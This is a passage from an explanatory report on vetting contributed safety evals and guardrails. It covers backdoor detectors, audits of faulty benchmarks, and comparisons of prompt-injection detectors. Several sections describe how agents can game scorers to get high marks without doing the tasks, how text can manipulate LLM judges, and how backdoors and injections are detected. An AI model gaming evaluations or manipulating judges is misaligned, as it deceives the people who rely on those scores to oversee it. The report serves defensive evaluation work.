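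Its developers tested it with five kinds of trigger on three models and three datasets. For each pairing of model and dataset, the average detection rate was between 94% and 99.8%, and the average false positive rate was between 1.4% and 18.6%. It increased the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

Older methods did much worse on the one model used for comparison. A check for text with unusual predictability caught 54–90% of the attacks, depending on the dataset, but wrongly flagged 15–63% of harmless inputs. Removing suspicious words from the prompt caught no more than 20% of attacks on average. CleanGen caught 71–94%, but it wrongly flagged as many as 54% of harmless inputs on one dataset and more than doubled the time per answer.

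ConfGuard's results come from favourable conditions, in which the attacker had tampered with 10% of the training data and every backdoor produced a fixed sentence. The method would probably miss a backdoor that changes a model's attitude or words its answer differently each time. It also can't protect a guardrail whose whole answer is the word "safe", because it needs a long run of tokens to measure. On ordinary chat data, it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless inputs to one model, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles 100,000 requests a day.

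For tools that give short verdicts, using several judges may be more practical. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study by Maloyan and Namiot of text written to manipulate a judge while it is grading. Attackers got past individual defences 32–67% of the time, but a committee of seven judges built on different models cut their success to 10–19%. Seven judges cost roughly seven times as much to run as one. They also need different training data, because one bad batch in a shared contributed dataset could mislead the whole committee.

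## Audits of benchmarks for mistakes

Honest mistakes in a benchmark's questions, answer key or scorer can make its scores wrong, just as tampering can, and they are probably much more common. Since mid-2025, auditors have examined at least two dozen well-known benchmarks and found serious faults in most of them. Few of these are safety benchmarks, but safety evals have the same parts, and a mistake in one can make a dangerous model look safe.

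### Two conditions for a valid score

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmarks that give AI agents practical jobs, such as fixing software or using a website. Most items on the checklist concern one of two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

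τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, lacks task validity. In its airline section, 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should look up the rules and refuse. The scorer checks only that the booking records end up unchanged, so a program that returns an empty reply to everything passes all of these tasks. It scores 38% without knowing anything about airline tickets, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

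Running a do-nothing program before publication takes very little time and would have exposed the problem. Safety evals can have the same weakness. If a benchmark for refusing harmful requests contains no harmless ones, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. (One could also blame τ-bench's scorer, and Zhu and colleagues list the case under scoring checks later in the same paper. The fix matters more than the label.)

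KernelBench, which asks models to write small programs for graphics chips, overstates how often they write correct code by about 31 percentage points. It runs each program alongside a correct one on random inputs and compares the results. The scorer varies the numbers in those inputs but not their shape or memory layout, so programs that would fail on other shapes still pass.

Mistakes can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of them on live websites. Although nobody had edited the benchmark, changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and made the best open-source agent's score 28 points too low.

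Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and eight had design weaknesses that their developers did not acknowledge. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten for popularity and variety, which is better than choosing benchmarks they suspected of having faults. But they built the checklist partly from faults that other researchers had reported in some of the same benchmarks, so a failure rate of seven in ten may be too high for benchmarks in general. On the other hand, far fewer people have looked for mistakes in a little-known contributed eval.

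### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and asks a model to write the fix. The scorer runs tests that came with the original human fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Few volunteer projects could afford a review like this.

The first review of SWE-bench Verified left serious faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of its 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

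In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem is to add support for type hints to a diagram tool, but its tests require a function whose name the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% covers only problems that a strong model kept failing, where over-strict tests tend to turn up, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. The overall rate would be about 16% if the other 362 problems were all sound, but it is probably higher, because reviewing failures is a poor way to find tests that are too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Yu and colleagues that the tests accepted wrong fixes for 5.2% of the problems, and report that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

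OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recite parts of the problems or their solutions, which they had presumably seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

It later had to withdraw that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 to be broken, or 87% of those flagged and 34% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but the true figure could be higher because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks.

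The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The gap is worrying for anyone who wants to automate the review of safety evals, where a lenient test can let a bad guardrail through.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a better example of what happens when a project accepts test questions from strangers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper.

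Contributors had to supply an answer and a detailed solution to each question, along with their name and institution. The system then put the question to several leading language models and sent it on to reviewers only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Each received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, who graded it and suggested improvements. About 6,000 questions became candidates, and organisers and experts made the final selection from these. The public set has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep a private set to detect models over-trained on the public one.

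The filter keeps questions that models fail, so it favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked as having failed. Suppose (these figures are invented) that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that the models can answer 85% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps about 142 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 26% before a human reviewer sees any of them.

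The reviewers therefore needed to check the answers closely, but apparently they often didn't. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify its accuracy. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used its software and human experts to check the chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers according to published research. If that is right, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 71% on those subjects.

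Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) then checked their own benchmark and reported the results in a revised *Humanity's Last Exam*. They estimated that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. Some of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore comes from differences in method, such as what counts as a wrong answer when the literature is divided. Even the lower figure means that nearly one answer in five in the subset was in dispute after two rounds of review.

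After the exam's release, its makers invited the public to report errors. Scale AI explains that they also removed questions that a web search could easily answer and replaced some of them from a backup pool, though this does not address wrong answers. FutureHouse released its own smaller, vetted set. The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam as a legacy test, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

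A project that collects questions for a safety eval could avoid many of these mistakes by having a second expert answer each question without seeing the answer key. This costs more than having someone read the supplied solution and judge whether it is plausible. But the organisers had half a million dollars for prizes, which they awarded to questions that were hard and well regarded. They could have held back part of each prize until someone had confirmed the answer.

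### Four audits from 2026

By 2026, language models could do much of the auditing. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, which looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scorer and computing environment.

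*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to check recorded passes, mostly using the logs and files that benchmarks already save.

| Audit | Examined | Found | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 benchmarks | All 10 open to gaming; 219 flaws in total | No figure for the 219 flaws, but test runs demonstrated the worst |
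| Tu and colleagues | 152 tasks from 2 benchmarks | Flaws in both | 12 flaws in one; in the other, the tool matched 20 of 24 that experts had found |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 failures from 5 benchmarks | 23 wrong verdicts, from 4 of the 5 | People reviewed 104 of the 150 |
| Sediqin and colleagues | 264 passes from 2 benchmarks | 169 passes failed at least one check | All 87 verdicts of unearned answers that they checked by hand held up |

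### Benchmarks that agents can game

BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, scans for flaws, and then writes a test run designed to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The run has to use the benchmark's official procedure and only the information and actions that a model would have. These runs scored almost full marks on nine of the ten benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight types:

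- poor separation between the agent and the scorer
- answers within the agent's reach
- scorers that execute the agent's code
- LLM judges that the agent's text can manipulate
- loose text matching
- gaps in the scoring logic
- trust in output that the agent can alter
- excessive permissions

They also turned the types into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. The last group asks for adversarial tests before release.

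Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. A maintainer with only an hour should therefore read the shared scoring code before the individual questions.

Repairs often failed. After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, the original test run stopped working on almost all of them, but BenchJack found new ways to get high scores. Only four patches cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. The others couldn't fix basic design choices, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching brought the share below 10%. On two of those, BenchJack found no remaining vulnerable tasks, though some may still exist.

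SWE-Bench Pro was one of those four, although OpenAI judged about 30% of its tasks broken. A benchmark can be hard to game and still mark correct work as wrong. (Wang and colleagues actually misreport OpenAI's earlier audit. They write that flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified could pass incorrect solutions, whereas OpenAI's headline finding was about tests that reject correct ones.)

### Contradictions within a task

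BenchGuard looks for more innocent mistakes. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found one task whose instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another task asked for a list of molecules in chemical notation, but its scorer looked for drug names. Nine subject experts had helped to review the benchmark but missed both mistakes. The benchmark's authors confirmed all 12 flaws that Tu and colleagues count.

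Those 12 can't show how many flaws BenchGuard missed, since the audit itself had found them. BIXBench, a biology benchmark, is a fairer test because experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20. All five also flagged a problem that the experts had not marked, which was that one reference solution silently dropped two samples.

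The five-model audit of these 50 tasks cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes, but it produced 383 findings. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort the 272 that didn't match the experts' revisions. They judged 24 of these to be strong candidates, and removing duplicates left five clusters of problems. An hour is reasonable for 50 tasks, but the sorting probably requires someone who knows the subject. Proving a finding also takes longer than sorting it.

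### Wrong failures and doubtful passes

Dong and colleagues examined 150 failed runs by agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. In the final count, the agent had succeeded but the scorer rejected its work in 16 runs, and the task was impossible in seven, including one that involved the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. These 23 runs make up 15.3% of the failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%.

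Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard, since on the 104 shared runs one group called 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. Without screenshots, one model found eight wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

If an eval measures whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack, each run wrongly scored as a failure makes the agent look less dangerous than it is. Dong and colleagues examined no passes, so they can't say how often scorers wrongly pass a run.

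Sediqin and colleagues did look at passes, on Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. They trusted a pass only if it met four conditions:

- The scorer gives the same result when run again on the saved output.
- The answer traces back to something the agent computed or read.
- The agent made no serious false claim about its work.
- The result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

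Only the last of the four conditions needs new runs. On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 passes (23%) met all four, as did 76 of 180 (42%) on Terminal-Bench.

The other passes were not necessarily scoring mistakes. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 failed the last condition, which often reflects an erratic agent rather than a flaw in the benchmark. The clearest sign of a faulty record is that the scorer gives a different result when it is run again. On Agents' Last Exam, between two and nine recorded passes per model became failures when Sediqin and colleagues reran the scorer.

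The check for unearned answers is also much more reliable when it finds one than when it finds none. The researchers confirmed all 87 of the verdicts they checked by hand. But when they planted unearned answers in clean runs, the method caught 36 of 38 in an easy version of the test and only 2 of 45 in a harder one.

Such checks require saved logs, which a project could ask contributors to submit with an eval. A maintainer could then question a claimed score before paying to reproduce it.

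### Whether checklists reward paperwork

Contributors may learn to fill in checklists without improving anything. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist offers some support for this concern, since it awards a point for each item a benchmark satisfies, and some items ask only for disclosure. Zhu and colleagues use BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, as their example of good reporting, yet they also cite research showing that errors in BIRD's answers significantly distort its scores. They cite SWE-bench Verified for the item about having people verify the tests, but OpenAI later found faulty tests in that benchmark despite three expert reviews per problem.

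The best evidence that the checklist is useful comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to it and found two problems. For one type of attack, the scorer accepted a trace in a log as proof of success, which overstated agents' performance by 32.5 percentage points. For another, agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs because of a shortcut in the network set-up, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

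This evidence comes from one benchmark, revised by the people who wrote the checklist. Nobody seems to have compared benchmarks built with a checklist to benchmarks built without one. Still, it shows that checklist items can be useful when answering them requires running something. A do-nothing agent should fail, a known correct solution should pass, and so should a second correct solution that takes a different approach. Projects with their own checklists, such as the one Inspect Evals has for contributed evals, can ask for the output of those runs instead of a ticked box.

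## Tests of the performance that contributors claim

A benchmark with sound tasks and a working scorer can still produce a misleading number. Contributors choose what to test, what to compare it with and which result to report, and these choices can inflate a claim without anyone lying.

### Test data that resemble the training data

PIGuard is an open-source classifier that detects prompt injection, text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides this text in something the model reads for its user, such as an email. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai tested ten detectors on emails and tables from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) reports that PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, and that no other detector did consistently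 well on both. Mozilla.ai described the task as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the detectors had learned from. WashU Engineering, where PIGuard was developed, publicised the result in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, searched PIGuard's training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's own BIPIA test were new to PIGuard, but they came from the same generator as the ones it had trained on and were placed in the same kinds of email and table. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 95.1% of these attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent handling email, travel bookings and bank payments.

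Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is normal practice, and PIGuard's developers hid nothing. Liu could find the overlap only because they had published their training data. Of the 15 detectors in the study, only one other came with enough information for such a check.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much detectors' scores are inflated by testing them on examples from the datasets they were trained on. He trained classifiers on a collection of 18 datasets and tested them both on unused examples from the same datasets and on a whole dataset left out of training. The average AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when he left out whole datasets. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that dataset was left out.

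Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. Mozilla.ai's comparison had the same weakness, because all its attacks came from BIPIA and all its harmless prompts from another collection. A detector that flagged anything resembling an email would have scored very well on the email test.

### The best of several tries

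Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose a contributor builds ten versions of a guardrail that each really block 90% of harmful prompts, and tests each version on a different random sample of 200 such prompts. By chance, the best of the ten will score about 93% on average. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions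 can inflate a result about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the related versions are. They also examined 394 gaps between neighbouring entries on a different leaderboard and found 391 too small to rule out chance, even if nobody had tested extra versions.

Developers can also select their best results openly. Alibaba's guardrail Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, which treat borderline cases differently. The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. The report states this clearly, but a user has to choose a mode before knowing which one will suit their traffic. A maintainer can ask contributors how many versions and settings they tried and request the scores for all of them.

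### Missing false positive rates

In Fomin's tests, a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. A contributor who reported only the first figure would make the detector look almost perfect.

PIGuard wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts in Mozilla.ai's email test, although Mozilla.ai's post calls it "permissive enough to allow benign prompts through". The post gives no false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. PIGuard caught 96% of 11,250 email attacks, or 10,800. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 79%, so it must also have wrongly flagged about 2,870 of the 11,248 harmless prompts. The figures for tables give almost the same rate.

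A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. Meta's Prompt Guard is a family of small classifiers for prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reported that the first version caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 3.9%. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the page for a later version, reports that the first version had an AUC of 0.987 in a new test but caught only 21.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Part of the drop may come from the different test data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a detector with an average AUC of 0.935 caught 12.5% of attacks when its developers set it to a 1% false positive rate.

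Contributors should report the detection rate at a stated, low false positive rate, because guardrails with similar detection rates can differ a lot in how often they block harmless queries. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two guardrails each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but one also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones and the other 1.3%.

### Weak comparisons

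A new guardrail looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline, and it is easy to choose a weak baseline by accident. Fomin had the same language model look for indirect injections using four different sets of instructions. Its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. A contributor who happened to use the worst instructions for the baseline would report a large improvement over an LLM judge.

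Developers can also choose tests that suit their own product. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) are unusually open about this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Their guardrail ranks third of 35 on 19 groups of tests, but fifth without the three groups they wrote themselves. It caught 99.9% of the Russian prompt injections in one test set, but they disclose that at least 27.1% of that set overlaps with the guardrail's training data. They also warn that a rival's low score may be due to how they ran it.

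### What independent testers measured

Liu's study is the most useful independent test for anyone choosing a guardrail for agents. To get harmless data, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench and recorded what the tools returned. Liu then planted published attacks in the data and ran the calls again. The faults in τ-bench's scorer don't matter here, because Liu used only the tool outputs.

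The table compares earlier claims with Liu's results. All the measured detection rates are at a 1% false positive rate. The last column shows how often each detector flagged harmless tool outputs at its default setting, with the AgentDojo figure first and the τ-bench figure second.

| Detector | Earlier claim | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA | False positives by default |
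|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 71.4% of indirect injections at 1% false positives (Meta) | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 31.9%, 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 97.5% of jailbreaks at 1% (Meta) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6%, 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 88.7% of jailbreaks at 1% (Meta) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 94–96% on BIPIA (Mozilla.ai) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5%, 11.0% |
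| Horizon-Labs | – | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0%, 0.7% |

The lower numbers for Prompt Guard 2 don't disprove Meta's figures, which concern jailbreaks typed directly by a user, but they do show that a good score on one kind of attack is a poor guide to performance on another. The gap for Prompt Guard 1 is harder to excuse, because both the claim and the measurements concern indirect injections.

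If the agent had stopped whenever PIGuard raised a flag, about 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks would have failed because of false positives. For example, PIGuard flagged an output confirming that a password had been updated.

Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Its developers trained it on inputs that looked like tool outputs. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training datasets most likely to contain them. All these detectors would probably catch fewer attacks in real use, because attackers can adapt to a particular detector.

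Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 145 new prompts he wrote, 135 of them harmful, and on a larger set of public prompts. The scores below show the accuracy of five of the models, meaning the share of all prompts that each sorted correctly.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmless prompts not passed |
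|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% |

Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, though he acknowledges he can't prove it. Alternatively, the new prompts may have been harder. Many of them put a harmful request in a business or research setting. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a real supplier might also ask. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail that allowed this prompt did not obviously make a mistake.

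The size of the drop is uncertain for other reasons too. The public set included hundreds of harmless prompts, which most of the models handled well, and the sources Young lists add up to 100 more prompts than his stated total. Qwen3Guard's score of 33.8% comes from only 145 new prompts, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 27% to 42%, although a fall from 91% is far too large to be chance.

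The score on new prompts, reported with the false positive rate, is a better measure of a guardrail than the gap between the two scores. Young argues that the gap should be the main measure, but that would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which has the smallest gap even though it got only about half of each set right and failed to pass a third of harmless prompts.

False positive rates also depend on the test. Detectors ranked fairly similarly by false positive rate on Liu's two agent benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.28 for detection. But *TRACE* (2026) describes Google's ShieldGemma models as severely over-cautious, while the medical study found that one of them wrongly blocked only 1.3% of queries. Maintainers should measure false positives on traffic like their own users', which takes little effort because it requires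 no attacks.

### Reproducing a score

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the Inspect Evals project checks the scores its contributors report. The contributor runs a leading model on the new version of an eval and compares the result with the published one. A difference of up to 5% either way is acceptable, but larger differences require investigation. These are fairly common, often because the original authors did not publish their exact settings.

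Contributors run the whole dataset if they can afford to. Otherwise they run a random subset, either 10–20% of the data or as much as $100 will buy. Abbas and colleagues concede that using a subset adds noise and may miss rare but important cases.

Sampling noise can be as large as the tolerance. Suppose an eval has 1,000 questions, the published score is 80%, and a maintainer runs 100 questions chosen at random. If the 5% tolerance means five percentage points, a correct version would fail the check about 15% of the time, and a version with a true score of 74% would pass about 45% of the time.

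Five points is also a wide margin for a guardrail. A guardrail that blocks 93% of harmful prompts would count as matching one that blocks 98%, although it misses three and a half times as many. A match doesn't rule out training on the test either, since PIGuard's BIPIA score held up when Liu measured it.

A maintainer comparing two scores needs to know that they measure the same thing. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold policy and test software. It also records whether each score is published or measured, and has a flag for guardrails trained on the test data.

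Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one run may not be enough. Mozilla.ai ran an LLM judge called FlowJudge three times on the same data and got the same overall score each time. But the individual verdicts agreed only weakly across runs, with a kappa of about 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A maintainer who compared only the overall scores would have thought the judge was stable.

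Abbas and colleagues decide how many runs are worth paying for by first running 100 questions ten times each. They then calculate the average variance between runs of the same question and the variance between the questions' average scores. There are enough runs when the first variance, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the second. If the variances were 0.06 and 0.15, for example, four runs would reduce the first to 0.015, a tenth of the second. More runs would then add little, and the money would be better spent on more questions.

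**Paired comparison.** A contributor often claims that a new version beats the old one. The best test gives both versions the same prompts and looks at the difference on each:

SE = SD_d / √N

95% interval = d̄ ± 1.96 × SE

Here *N* is the number of prompts. For each prompt, *d* is the new version's score minus the old version's, so it is 1 if only the new version was right, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 if they did equally well. *d̄* is the average of these differences, and *SD_d* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. *SE* is the standard error, the typical amount by which *d̄* differs from the true value by chance.

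Suppose both versions get 500 harmful prompts, with these (invented) results:

| | Old version blocks | Old version misses |
|---|---|---|
| New version blocks | 440 | 25 |
| New version misses | 10 | 25 |

The new version blocks 465 prompts (93%) and the old one 450 (90%), so *d̄* is 0.03. *SD_d* is about 0.263, and dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 0.0118. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, though it may be very small. If the maintainer treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would run from −0.5 to 6.5 points and would not rule out a decline. Pairing narrows the interval because it removes the effect of some prompts being harder than others.

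The maintainer should repeat the comparison on harmless prompts, since the new version may block more harmful prompts just by blocking more of everything.

### What a small test can establish

A contributor's reported 95% block rate may mean that the guardrail blocked 190 of 200 harmful prompts. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, shows that this result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 91% to 97%. At the low end, the guardrail would miss about three times as many harmful prompts as at the high end.

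A guardrail that catches all 300 harmful prompts in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. The chance that a guardrail with that miss rate catches 300 in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect run is 3 divided by the number of tests.

The same rule applies to false positives. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. A guardrail with a 1% false positive rate blocks 10,000 of every million harmless requests. To support a claimed rate of 0.1%, a contributor would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single flag.

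These calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the guardrail will receive. A contributor's prompts rarely are, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. For example, 300 near-copies of one attack provide little more information than a single test.

### Private test data

The most direct protection against training on the test is to use prompts the contributor has never seen. Access to data similar to the test can raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

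Building a private test set of 300 prompts takes 50 hours if two people each spend five minutes on every prompt, one to write it and the other to check the label. The maintainers must also keep the prompts secret, which is difficult when a contribution sends text to an outside service, as the PolicyAI rail does. A contributor who can submit version after version and see each score will gradually fit the guardrail to the private set without reading it. Limiting the number of attempts would slow this down.

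Abbas and colleagues say that every organisation restricts access to its private tests in its own way, which makes it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on them. They propose a trusted central system for holding and running such tests, but no standard system existed when they wrote in 2025.

The main objection to a secret test is that nobody else can check it. Meta's 97.5% figure for Prompt Guard 2 comes from a private benchmark, so outsiders can't tell whether its prompts were easy or its labels correct. Oblakov and colleagues likewise keep their evaluation sets and code internal. Even the answer keys of famous public benchmarks contain many errors. A private one may well have just as many, and far fewer people could notice them.

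This objection is strongest when developers test their own products, since they gain from a high score. A maintainer who tests a stranger's guardrail has less reason to make the test easy, but can still make mistakes. A rejected contributor may therefore reasonably ask to see the evidence. As a compromise, maintainers could publish a hash of the test set before using it, then release the prompts and all the scores once a new set replaces it. Anyone could then check the old decisions and confirm that the test had not changed after the hash was published. The project would have to keep writing new prompts, however.

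## Surveys and repository studies of maintainers' workload

Few open-source maintainers have the time to build a private test set. Most describe themselves as unpaid, and many now also have to deal with contributions that a language model wrote in seconds. There is good evidence that maintainers' workload has grown, but much less evidence that they are letting more bad changes through.

### Pay, hours and security work before 2025

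The best-known surveys come from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to keep their software secure and so had an interest in showing that pay matters. They predate most AI-generated contributions and are now history. More than 300 maintainers answered the 2023 survey, according to Security Magazine's *Over half of maintainers unaware of new security standards initiatives*. Help Net Security's *Unpaid open source maintainers struggle with increased security demands* gives these results on pay and hours:

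| How maintainers described themselves | Share of respondents | Share of that group working over 20 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid hobbyists | 60% | 7% |
| Semi-professionals, with some income from the work | 23% | 27% |
| Professionals, with most or all of their income from it | 13% | 81% |

Together, these figures mean that only about a fifth of respondents spent more than 20 hours a week on their projects. Tidelift's *The more maintainers get paid, the more they work on open source* describes a direct correlation between pay and hours worked. Causation may run in both directions, since someone who already spends 30 hours a week on a popular project has a better chance of finding a sponsor.

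Tidelift repeated the survey in mid-2024, a few months after the xz backdoor became public. More than 400 people responded, according to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. On average they spent 11% of their time on security, according to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*, and 66% had become less trusting of pull requests from non-maintainers since the xz attack. For a hobbyist who works ten hours a week, 11% is about 66 minutes for all security work, including vetting. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* cites a separate survey of open-source contributors, who also reported spending very little time on security.

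In Tidelift's 2024 survey, 60% of maintainers had quit or considered quitting. The Linux Foundation cites 59% from other Tidelift results. Both figures combine maintainers who quit with those who once considered it, so they can't show how many projects will lose a maintainer. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* lists the reasons Tidelift's respondents gave, including loss of interest (51%), burnout (44%) and too little pay (38%). The share who said the work took too much time had fallen from 44% to 36%.

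### How many AI-generated contributions arrive

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 1.2 million pull requests to 294 popular projects. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and used it to forecast 2025. The actual number of pull requests was 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week.

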